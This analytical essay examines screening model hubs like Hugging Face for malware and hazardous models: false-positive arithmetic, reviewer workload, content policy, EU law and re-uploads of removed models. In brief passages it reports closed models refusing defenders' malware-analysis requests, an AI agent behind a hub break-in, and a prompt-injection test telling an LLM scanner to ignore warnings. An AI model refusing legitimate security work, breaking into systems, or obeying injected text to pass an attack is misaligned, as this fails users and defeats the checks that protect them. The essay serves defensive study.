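A test that passes 99% of harmless uploads can still be wrong about most of the uploads it flags, because hazardous uploads are rare. Nobody appears to have run a hazard screen across a whole hub, so the closest evidence comes from malware scanning.

### Flags on the hub today

In March 2025 JFrog, which sells a rival scanner, examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe". It reported that more than 96% of them were harmless. One was a test file with a harmless use of `getattr` that JFrog's scanner clears.

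JFrog had a commercial reason to stress its rivals' mistakes, but later academic work also found false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Hugging Face showed pickle-scan results for 8,859 of the files, labelling 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr`, so the false alarm JFrog had described was still common more than a year later. Malware is probably rarer in popular repositories than elsewhere, so these results do not show that every "unsafe" label on the hub is wrong.

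Ali and Case checked a broader sample of 10,000 recent uploads. The four static scanners flagged 565 models between them, but only eight of those (1.4%) were malicious, even though the scanners wrongly flagged only 5.6% of the harmless models. Most of the false alarms came from functions that ordinary models also use. In another test, ModelAudit matched ordinary weight files to a pattern for a known security flaw and misidentified the names of some model parameters as dangerous Python functions.

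Only one of those four scanners, picklescan, is part of Hugging Face's pipeline, so visitors to the hub do not see all of these flags. They do see flags from Protect AI, which had reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. The flagged models made up about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned and averaged nearly seven issues each. Protect AI did not say how many of them were malicious, though under its policy that number matters less than it does to JFrog.

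### What a file could do, or what it does

Protect AI considers it correct to flag a harmless file that can run code, because it objects to the ability itself, while JFrog looks for evidence of harm and counts the same flag as a false alarm. JFrog's 96% figure for false alarms would be much lower if it counted every file able to run arbitrary code as a real problem.

Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) name the two standards in *Beyond F1*, a study from eBay. A file has "deserialization capability" if it contains something that could run code when a user opens it, and "specimen maliciousness" if it actually carries an attack. ModelAudit flagged 60 of the 65 groups of harmless files in their test set. They counted all 60 as false positives because they were testing for attacks, but they note that such a warning may still be useful to someone who wants to avoid executable files altogether.

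Neither scanner always follows its company's policy. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, uploaded test models to Hugging Face with Hugging Face's permission. Some contained a Lambda layer whose code did nothing. Protect AI's scanner labelled these "suspicious", as its policy would suggest. JFrog's labelled them "unsafe" and reported malicious code that was not there, although JFrog advertises that its scanner can clear such files. Protect AI's scanner also found no issue in one model whose Lambda layer opened a command shell, which JFrog's scanner caught. The test used only a few files, and both companies may have improved their scanners since.

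A hub that screened for hazardous models would also have to choose between looking for what a model could do and what it was made for. A test of ability would flag the official GLM-5.3 and any assistant built from it that kept its skills. Those flags would all be correct if the hub wanted to find models that could help an attacker, but nearly all would be false alarms if it wanted to find models made for attackers.

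Screening for the uploader's purpose would raise far fewer flags, but there is little evidence to base it on. When two companies disagree about a suspicious pickle file, a researcher can decompile the code and see what it does. Nobody can determine an uploader's intentions from a model's weights, and the best evidence is the model card, which the uploader writes. JFrog's method therefore has no real equivalent for hazardous models.

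A screen that combined a knowledge test with a refusal test would still flag a capable uncensored model made for writing crime novels. Whether that is a false alarm depends on whether the hub's rules allow such a model. Until somebody writes those rules, no one can measure a hazard screen's false-positive rate.

### The arithmetic of rare hazards

The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts. They use Düzgün's November count of 3,273,389 public model repositories.

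If the whole hub resembled Ali and Case's sample, the four static scanners would raise about 182,000 false flags and 2,600 correct ones. The real totals could be quite different, because their sample came from a few weeks of uploads in 2026 and older repositories may contain more pickle files or fewer demonstration attacks.

The table assumes that a hazard test catches 95% of the models it is meant to detect. It shows the results if the hub contains 6,500 such models, roughly the number Transformer found with tags such as "abliterated", and if it contains only 100. The smaller number is a guess at how many might be both very capable and willing to help with anything. The last column assumes that a reviewer spends half an hour on each flag.

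| Hazardous models on the hub | False-positive rate | Hazardous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,500 | 1% | 6,175 | 32,700 | 16% | 19,400 |
| 6,500 | 0.1% | 6,175 | 3,270 | 65% | 4,700 |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 32,700 | 0.3% | 16,400 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 3,270 | 2.8% | 1,700 |

Almost every model on the hub is harmless, so the number of false flags hardly depends on how many are hazardous. Narrowing the definition of "hazardous" therefore makes each flag less likely to be correct, unless the test also becomes more accurate. With 100 hazardous models, half of the flags would be right only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless model in 34,000.

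A tester would also have to show that the test was that accurate. If a test flags none of *n* harmless models, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To demonstrate a rate of one in 34,000, the tester would have to run it on roughly 100,000 harmless models without a false flag.

With fingerprint matching, each upload also gets several chances to match something by accident. If one comparison has a false-match rate of *f*, the chance that an upload falsely matches at least one of *k* listed models is:

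1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If *f* is 0.1% and the list has 37 models, as many as the base models in Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, about 3.6% of harmless uploads would match at least one entry. That is nearly 120,000 repositories. This estimate assumes that the errors are independent and that the hub compares every upload with every entry. A hub could avoid most of these comparisons by checking each upload only against models with the same structure, but a long list would still produce more false matches than a short one.

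Combining scanners can catch more attacks, but it can also add false alarms. Digregorio and colleagues found that Hugging Face's overall label for a file is the most severe one that any scanner gives it. This helped in one case, where only Protect AI's scanner detected an attack, but it also changed the label on harmless Lambda layers from "suspicious" to "unsafe".

False alarms would also be spread unevenly across the hub. A test about nerve agents is unlikely to flag a speech-recognition model, but it might well flag a model that a university trained on toxicology papers. Even if the average rate were low, many of the false alarms would fall on people doing legitimate work in biology, chemistry or computer security.

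An error about a popular base model would be worse. If a hub judged Qwen hazardous by mistake and applied that judgement to its descendants, it could wrongly flag more than 170,000 repositories, about 5% of the hub.

### How long would the reviews take?

PyPI, the main public site for sharing Python packages, introduced automated malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community, who said the checks had raised so many false alarms that they were of little or no use.

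Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 new releases and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, so at one minute per report, the real malware alone took up all of that time. This helps explain why the administrators considered even a 0.01% false-positive rate too high, although it would have meant only about two false alarms a week. The detection tools that Vu and colleagues tested had false-positive rates between 15% and 97%.

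Detection has since improved. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1% and run on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) reports 144 flagged packages out of 64,348, and 113 of the 144 were malicious. Two people checked each flagged package, and a security expert then reviewed the suspicious ones. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstrations uploaded as tests, and the other six were pranks, such as a package that displayed the words "Crazy Thursday".

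These figures are encouraging for a hub because the daily volumes are similar. PyPI received about 2,500 packages a day in the first trial, and Hugging Face gains about 2,800 model repositories a day. Confirmed malware made up 0.18% of packages in the second trial, close to the 0.2% in the first two rows of the table. A hazard screen with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about three false flags a day on new repositories, which one reviewer could check in a morning. At 1% it would raise 28 a day, which would take 14 hours to review.

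But the developers of both PyPI scanners were reporting on their own tools, and their reviewers had code to read. A reviewer can often confirm a password-stealing package in a minute by finding the line that sends the passwords away. Checking a hazard flag would mean reading the model's answers, deciding whether the chemistry is right and considering whether the same information is in a textbook. That may take more than half an hour, and few people are qualified to do it.

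The backlog would be the larger job. The 185,000 malware flags in the illustration would take about 3,100 hours to review at one minute each, or less than two years for one person. The 38,900 hazard flags in the first row would take eleven people a year at half an hour each. In the third row, reviewers would spend about 170 hours for each hazardous model they found. Hugging Face could afford eleven reviewers more easily than PyPI's volunteers could, but it would have to find eleven people able to judge advice about weapons and willing to do it all day.

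### Ways to reduce false alarms

A second test can remove many of the false alarms from the first. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes a malware scan that first finds models that run code when they load, then checks whether that code is malicious.

Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, along similar lines. A program follows a pickle's instructions without running the dangerous ones and records how the file would use each function that isn't on PyTorch's trusted list. A language model then uses that record to classify the file as malicious or harmless. On a test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Picklescan also caught all the malicious files it could read, but it wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. Picklescan's false-positive rate was only 6% in the earlier seven-tool comparison,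 so the rate depends heavily on which files the testers choose.

DITTO is more accurate but slower, taking 4.2 seconds per file compared with 0.2 seconds for picklescan. In seven of its 20 false alarms over three runs, the language model's output gave reasons why the file was harmless but still labeled it malicious. At the rate of malware in Ali and Case's sample, DITTO would raise about 78 flags per 10,000 models, of which eight would be correct. That is a precision of 10%, but reviewers would have about a seventh as many flags to check as the four static scanners produced.

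When Qin and colleagues replaced DITTO's language model with a small one from OpenAI, false alarms fell from seven to three, but the scanner missed 24 malicious files. Most of the missed files were demonstrations that ran a harmless command, such as printing a message. The OpenAI model had in effect applied a standard closer to JFrog's. A small Google model made no mistakes on the same files. A hub that let a language model make the final decision could therefore change its policy by accident when it updated the model.

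A hazard screen might use a short refusal test as its first stage and a longer test of knowledge as its second. Suppose each stage catches 95% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, the 32,700 false flags in the first row of the table would fall to about 330, and precision would rise from 16% to 95%. The hub would catch only 90% of the hazardous models, because each stage misses some.

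The two tests' errors probably wouldn't be independent, though. A harmless model for training emergency doctors might fail both because it answers blunt questions about poisons and knows a great deal about them. If a fifth of the harmless models that failed the first test also failed the second, about 6,500 false flags would remain and precision would be 47%. The second test is most useful if it measures something quite different from the first.

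An uploader could also try to influence the second stage. Qin and colleagues hid an attack in a pickle next to a message telling the language model to ignore all warnings, and DITTO still caught it. This was a single preliminary test, and they acknowledge that a more sophisticated message might work. A hazardous model's answers could likewise include such messages.

Reviewers could also start with the most popular uploads. At a 1% false-positive rate, scanning the 44,000 repositories that receive almost all downloads would produce about 440 false flags, which would take about 220 hours to review. This order makes sense for malware, since a malicious file does no harm until somebody downloads it. Of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's first scan, 35 had no recorded downloads when ModelShield found them, including one of the two pieces of real malware. The order makes less sense for hazardous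 models, because a single download may be enough to cause harm.

Grouping related uploads saves more work without ignoring the unpopular ones. A reviewer who has seen that YOLO uses `getattr` to fetch its own processing function doesn't need to check the next thousand YOLO models for the same thing. If the 32,700 false flags fell into groups of 20 on average, reviewers would make about 1,600 decisions, which would take about 800 hours. But a wrong decision would apply to the whole group, and an uploader could exploit a cleared group by training one of its models on dangerous material. The hub would have to check that each model in the group was still similar enough to the one the reviewer had seen.

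A hub can also reduce its false alarms by giving no verdict on difficult files, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. In Lan and colleagues' test, every verdict ModelScan gave was correct, but it gave one for only 67 of the 135 groups of files with known answers. A hazard screen would receive many uploads that it could not load or query. If it passed them all, uploaders could evade it by making their models awkward to run. If it flagged them all, and they made up just 2% of the hub, reviewers would have another 65,000 uploads to check.

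PyPI now gets much of its malware detection from outside researchers, who scan packages and report what they find to the administrators. The researchers sort the results first, so the administrators see fewer false alarms. *CHASE* (2026), a study of malicious Python packages, describes automation as still a critical challenge for PyPI and cites a survey in which operators of package sites named false alarms as a major barrier to it. Outside researchers could also scan for hazardous models and sort the results, but fewer of them would have a commercial reason to.

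### How people respond to warnings

According to JFrog, more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face carried a "suspicious" label in March 2025, and users respond by ignoring the label. That response is plausible, but JFrog gives no measurements of it. Digregorio and colleagues also warn that false positives could make users take the label less seriously, though they did not test this either. In Qin and colleagues' sample, about a third of the pickle files with results had a "caution" label. Someone who often uses pickle models would see that label too often to easily treat it as a reason to stop.

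There is better evidence that people find scanning reassuring. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 of them (74%) said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files. On average, respondents rated their comfort with loading a Keras model at 4.5 out of 10 with a setting called "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on, although the researchers had found several ways to run malicious code despite that setting. The survey was small and recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold more widely.

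A "safe" label can give false reassurance. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two attacks in the Skops format, which none of the hub's scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both files "safe". A hazard screen that labelled every unflagged model "safe" would repeat this mistake on a larger scale, because the label would also cover models the screen had never tested. A separate label for untested models would be more accurate, although most models on the hub would probably carry it at first.

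Someone who sees a malware warning usually wants to avoid the file, but some people who see a hazard warning may be looking for a hazardous model. Public labels would help them find the most capable ones, and would help them more if there were fewer false alarms. Hugging Face could instead show the flags only to its own reviewers. False flags would then take up the reviewers' time without teaching visitors to ignore warnings, but honest users would not learn which models had raised concern.

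## Who would set the rules and act on a flag?

A flag gives a hub a reason to review an upload, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. Once a reviewer confirms that a file is malware, the decision is easy, because hardly anyone has a legitimate use for it. A hazardous model, however, may have thousands of legitimate users, so the hub needs to match its response to how sure it is that the model is hazardous, and to follow a rule it published before the upload.

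### From a warning to a deletion

Hugging Face's content policy already lets it ask an uploader for changes, tag a repository, lower its ranking, restrict or remove it, or suspend the account, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also mentions gating, which makes users accept conditions before downloading.

| Response | Effect on someone who wants the model | Cost if the flag was wrong |
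|---|---|---|
| Warning label | They can ignore it | Some visitors avoid a harmless project |
| Conditions before download | They have to log in and accept terms | Programs that fetch the model automatically may fail |
| Lower ranking | They need a direct link | The project gains fewer new users |
| Disabling | They have to look elsewhere | Software that depends on the model may stop working until the hub restores it |
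| Deletion | They have to look elsewhere | The owner may lose the only copy |
| Account suspension | They lose access to everything the owner uploaded | The owner's harmless projects go too |

How sure the hub should be depends on what each response costs and prevents. Let *b* be the harm that a response prevents if the flag is right, *c* the harm that it does if the flag is wrong, and *p* the chance that the flag is right. The response is worthwhile when:

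*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

Suppose a warning prevents 3 units of harm if the model is hazardous and causes 1 unit if it is harmless. The hub should then warn visitors if more than one flag in four is correct. If deletion prevents 10 units and causes 90 in the same two cases, more than nine flags in ten have to be correct. In the earlier illustration with 6,500 hazardous models, 16% of flags were correct for a test with a 1% false-positive rate and 65% for one with a 0.1% rate. On these numbers, a flag from the first test would not justify even a warning, and a flag from the second would justify a warning but not a deletion.

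These numbers are invented, and people who disagree about screening would choose different ones. Someone who thinks that deleting a model might prevent a catastrophe could set *b* at 1,000, and then a 9% chance that the flag is right would be enough to justify deletion.

In most uncertain cases, disabling a repository is better than deleting it, because disabling stops downloads just as well and the hub can reverse it. In November, Hugging Face disabled the thirteen repositories that an AI agent had created. According to ThreatRoundup, the account behind them changed its name between uploads but kept the same ID number, so blocking the account by name would have missed the second batch.

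Malware needs a faster response than a hazardous model does. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from a page on another site, which let the attackers change the malware without touching the repository. A reviewer's verdict on such a repository could be out of date within an hour. A model's weights don't change unless somebody commits new ones, so a verdict on them lasts longer and the hub can take longer to reach one, though people may copy the model in the meantime.

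Anyone can report a repository to Hugging Face, but according to its *Moderation*, doing so opens a public discussion. That is reasonable for a broken model or a licence dispute, but a public report, like a public hazard label, could draw attention to a dangerous model. Hugging Face's moderators already review reports about comments and could receive hazard reports the same way.

### What the content policy prohibits

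Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* recorded no change between May 2026 and its last capture on 21 October, so this version was probably in force when the hub removed a hacking model in early October.

Two of its rules come close to covering hazardous models, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. One prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The other prohibits content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Neither rule concerns chemical or biological weapons. A scanner could test some of the policy's terms much more easily than others:

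| What the policy covers | What a scanner could test | What a person would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting malicious code | Whether a file attacks the computer | Whether a harmless demonstration counts |
| Cryptomining on the hub | Whether a program mines when it runs | Very little |
| Generating malicious code | Whether a model writes working malware | Whether a general coding model "attempts" this |
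| Content designed for unauthorised access | Words in the name, tags and description | What the uploader intended |
| Steps to limit the risk of child abuse or pro-terror material | Whether the description mentions any steps | Whether the steps were adequate |

ConductAtlas labels the last of these as a duty on Australian users. A hub could hardly check compliance by testing an image model, because a successful test would produce an illegal image.

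The rule on generating malicious code, read literally, would cover the official GLM-5.3 and most good coding models. Hugging Face hosts those, so it evidently reads the rule more narrowly. If the rule covers only models whose purpose is to write malware, it depends on intent, like the "designed to" rule.

GitHub faces the same problem with code and has an explicit method for judging a project's purpose. Its policy *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* says reviewers look at a project in context, including how its owner configured and marketed it. Its malware policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, allows security research that attackers could also use, and GitHub says it will "assume positive intention". A scanner could gather much of the evidence needed to judge purpose in this way.

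The model that Hugging Face removed in early October was a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, whose files users could get by accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. The removed model differed most obviously in its label, but that can't fully explain the removal, because other uploaders' models that openly advertised hacking also stayed up. If Hugging Face was applying a rule about what a model is designed for, the uploader could get around it by renaming the model. Hugging Face may have acted on a complaint about one model and not looked for others.

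Hugging Face has enforced its rules unevenly before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the hub removed models that imitated Xi's singing but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. A co-founder justified one removal partly by the company's ban on impersonation without consent, which seems to cover the Biden models too.

Vague rules are only part of the cause. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes models for making pornographic images of real celebrities, which the policy clearly forbids. After a reporter sent the company links, it removed some of the models and left others. A year later, seven of nine image-editing tools on the hub produced fake nude images when asked, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). Hugging Face had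 a rule in both cases, and in the first it also had links to the offending models. A hazard scanner would add to the work its moderators were already failing to keep up with.

Hugging Face could still write a clearer rule. Its policy allows it to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas, and changes bind anyone who keeps using the site ten days after the company posts them. A rule against distributing models that have had their refusals removed and exceed a certain cyber score would give a scanner definite criteria to test. But it would also prohibit models that security researchers use legitimately, and someone would have to set the score.

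### Who could supply a list or a threshold

Hugging Face could set the threshold itself, but it benefits from hosting as many models as possible and has no obvious expertise in weapons. It also has reason to value models that don't refuse requests. When it investigated the July break-in, leading closed models blocked its requests to analyse the malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, and the company advised other defenders to have a capable local model ready. This is good evidence that such models are useful for defence, although it comes from a company that distributes them.

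A change of ownership may soon complicate this further. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. In late October, Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI.

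Nvidia sells the hardware on which people run open models, so a strict screen could reduce its sales. It also says it is the hub's biggest contributor, with more than 500 models, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. Some of its Nemotron models descend from Qwen, so a list of dangerous base models that included Qwen would cover some of Nvidia's own products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned publicly for open weights and promises to keep the hub open to every model builder. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) predicts that rival chipmakers will distrust that promise. They might also suspect the motives behind any removal that hurt them.

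The hub's security partners would gain publicity from hazard warnings, as they do from malware warnings, but they would need outside help to judge what a model can do in virology.

Companies that develop closed models know the most about dangerous capabilities because they test their own models for them, but they also compete with the models they would be judging. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an essay from DeepLearning.AI, claims that these companies are "dramatically accelerating their lobbying efforts" against open models. The essay strongly favours open models and may exaggerate, but the companies do have a commercial interest in restricting them. Z.ai and other developers of open models have the opposite incentive, since they could lose users if their models were listed as hazardous.

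Government institutes have no product to sell, and Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already test open models. Their weakness is political. Axios reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, which would make a low American threshold look like a step towards one. President Trump has also disclosed owning Nvidia stock. Reuters found no indication that he was involved in the Justice Department's inquiries, but a list that affected Nvidia's hub would also raise the question of whether he was involved.

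Every evaluator has conflicts of interest, so a hub might do better to require agreement between two whose interests differ. If AISI and an institute in the developer's home country both rated a model as dangerous, commercial rivalry and national suspicion would be unlikely explanations. The hub could warn visitors or add conditions after one evaluator flagged a model, and disable it only if the second agreed. This would be slow, and governments might refuse to share tests that reveal what they know about weapons.

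### What the law requires

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what users store or to look for signs of illegal activity. An EU country therefore could not order Hugging Face to test every upload for hazards. Under Article 7, a host that voluntarily investigates in good faith does not lose its legal protection merely for doing so.

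A narrower order might be lawful. In a 2019 case about Facebook, decided under an earlier law with a similar prohibition, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could order a host to remove copies of a post the national court had found illegal. The order could also cover equivalent posts, if the host did not have to assess them itself. By analogy, a court that found a particular model illegal could probably order a hub to remove every copy with the same hash. An order to find all models with similar abilities would require the kind of assessment that the Court of Justice ruled out. Fingerprint matching falls between the two, and no court appears to have considered it.

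Under Article 6, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act quickly. A hazard flag would seldom give a host that knowledge, since a model that answers questions about poisons is not illegal in itself. For most hazardous models, a hub would be enforcing its own terms rather than the law.

Article 14 requires a host to apply its terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Removing one hacking model and leaving similar ones up is hard to defend under that standard unless they differ in a relevant way. Article 17 also requires the host to give the uploader its reasons whenever it removes, disables or demotes something, and to disclose whether it used automated tools. A warning label probably falls outside this rule. If the uploader of the October model was in the EU, Hugging Face should have explained the removal to them, even though it did not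 explain it to journalists.

Larger platforms must also accept appeals for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the appeals, so a hub cannot leave them entirely to the scanner. An uploader who still disagrees can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind either side. ConductAtlas' *EU Digital Services Act Dispute Resolution Right* quotes Hugging Face's commitment to take part in this process "in good faith".

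These appeals could take a lot of work. Suppose a hub disabled all 32,700 harmless models flagged by a test with a 1% false-positive rate. If one owner in five appealed and each appeal took half an hour, staff would spend about 3,270 hours on them, nearly two years of work for one person. Appeals against a test score would also be hard to judge fairly if the hub kept the test questions secret.

Hubs might be able to adapt the procedure for copyright complaints. If an uploader contests a complaint, Hugging Face passes the objection to the complainant, who then has 14 business days to take legal action. A hub could similarly ask the organisation that listed a model as dangerous to defend the listing within a fixed time, and restore the model if it doesn't.

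Most of the AI laws passed in 2025 and 2026 put their duties on developers, not on hosts. Some online safety laws come closer:

- **Australia.** A standard in force since December 2024 covers platforms that distribute AI models, and requires them to limit child abuse and pro-terror material. This probably explains the Australian clause in Hugging Face's policy. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, the regulator's guide for the public, still warns of reports that users upload models able to make non-consensual imagery.
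- **Britain.** The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, creates an offence of supplying a model made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. Like Hugging Face's policy, it turns on purpose.
- **United States.** Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to the images, not to the models that produce them.

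None of these requires a hub to screen models for the ability to help with weapons or hacking. An American ban on open models would affect hubs far more than any of these would. Nvidia has warned investors that government restrictions could harm the Hugging Face platform.

### Where removed models go

The best evidence on what happens after a site removes many models comes from image generation. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models that imitated real people. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, gave a reporter a spreadsheet of the deleted models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of them had reappeared on Hugging Face by July, helped by a batch-upload tool.

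That is about one deleted model in ten, on one other hub, within roughly two months. The rest may have disappeared or moved to sites the reporter did not check. The count also doesn't measure how many downloaders followed the models. The share that reappears could be higher for language models, since people may want them more, or lower, because hosting hundreds of gigabytes is expensive. The researchers' spreadsheet was enough to find the copies, so Hugging Face could have used the same list to stop them at upload if the two sites had shared it.

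Some users copy models in case the originals are removed. One Hugging Face organisation, "backups", holds 15 models, including a 685-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1. On its page, the organisation asks Hugging Face not to delete it and points out that the copies should take up no extra storage. The chunk matching that avoids nearly all of the extra storage would also let Hugging Face find the copies easily.

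Nobody has that control over torrents, in which people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. 0dev's *Torrenting and P2P networks emerge as legal, decentralized alternatives*, apparently an automated news digest, names two sites that list torrents of model weights and links the interest in them to fears about Nvidia's purchase. This is weak evidence of how many people use them. A torrent works only while somebody keeps sharing the file, so obscure models may be hard to get this way.

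Other users may stop downloading models altogether. The service that SC Media describes offers GLM-5.3 without its safeguards through a web browser, so customers do not need the hardware to run it. More people can use the model this way than by downloading it, though the company running the service can see what they ask.
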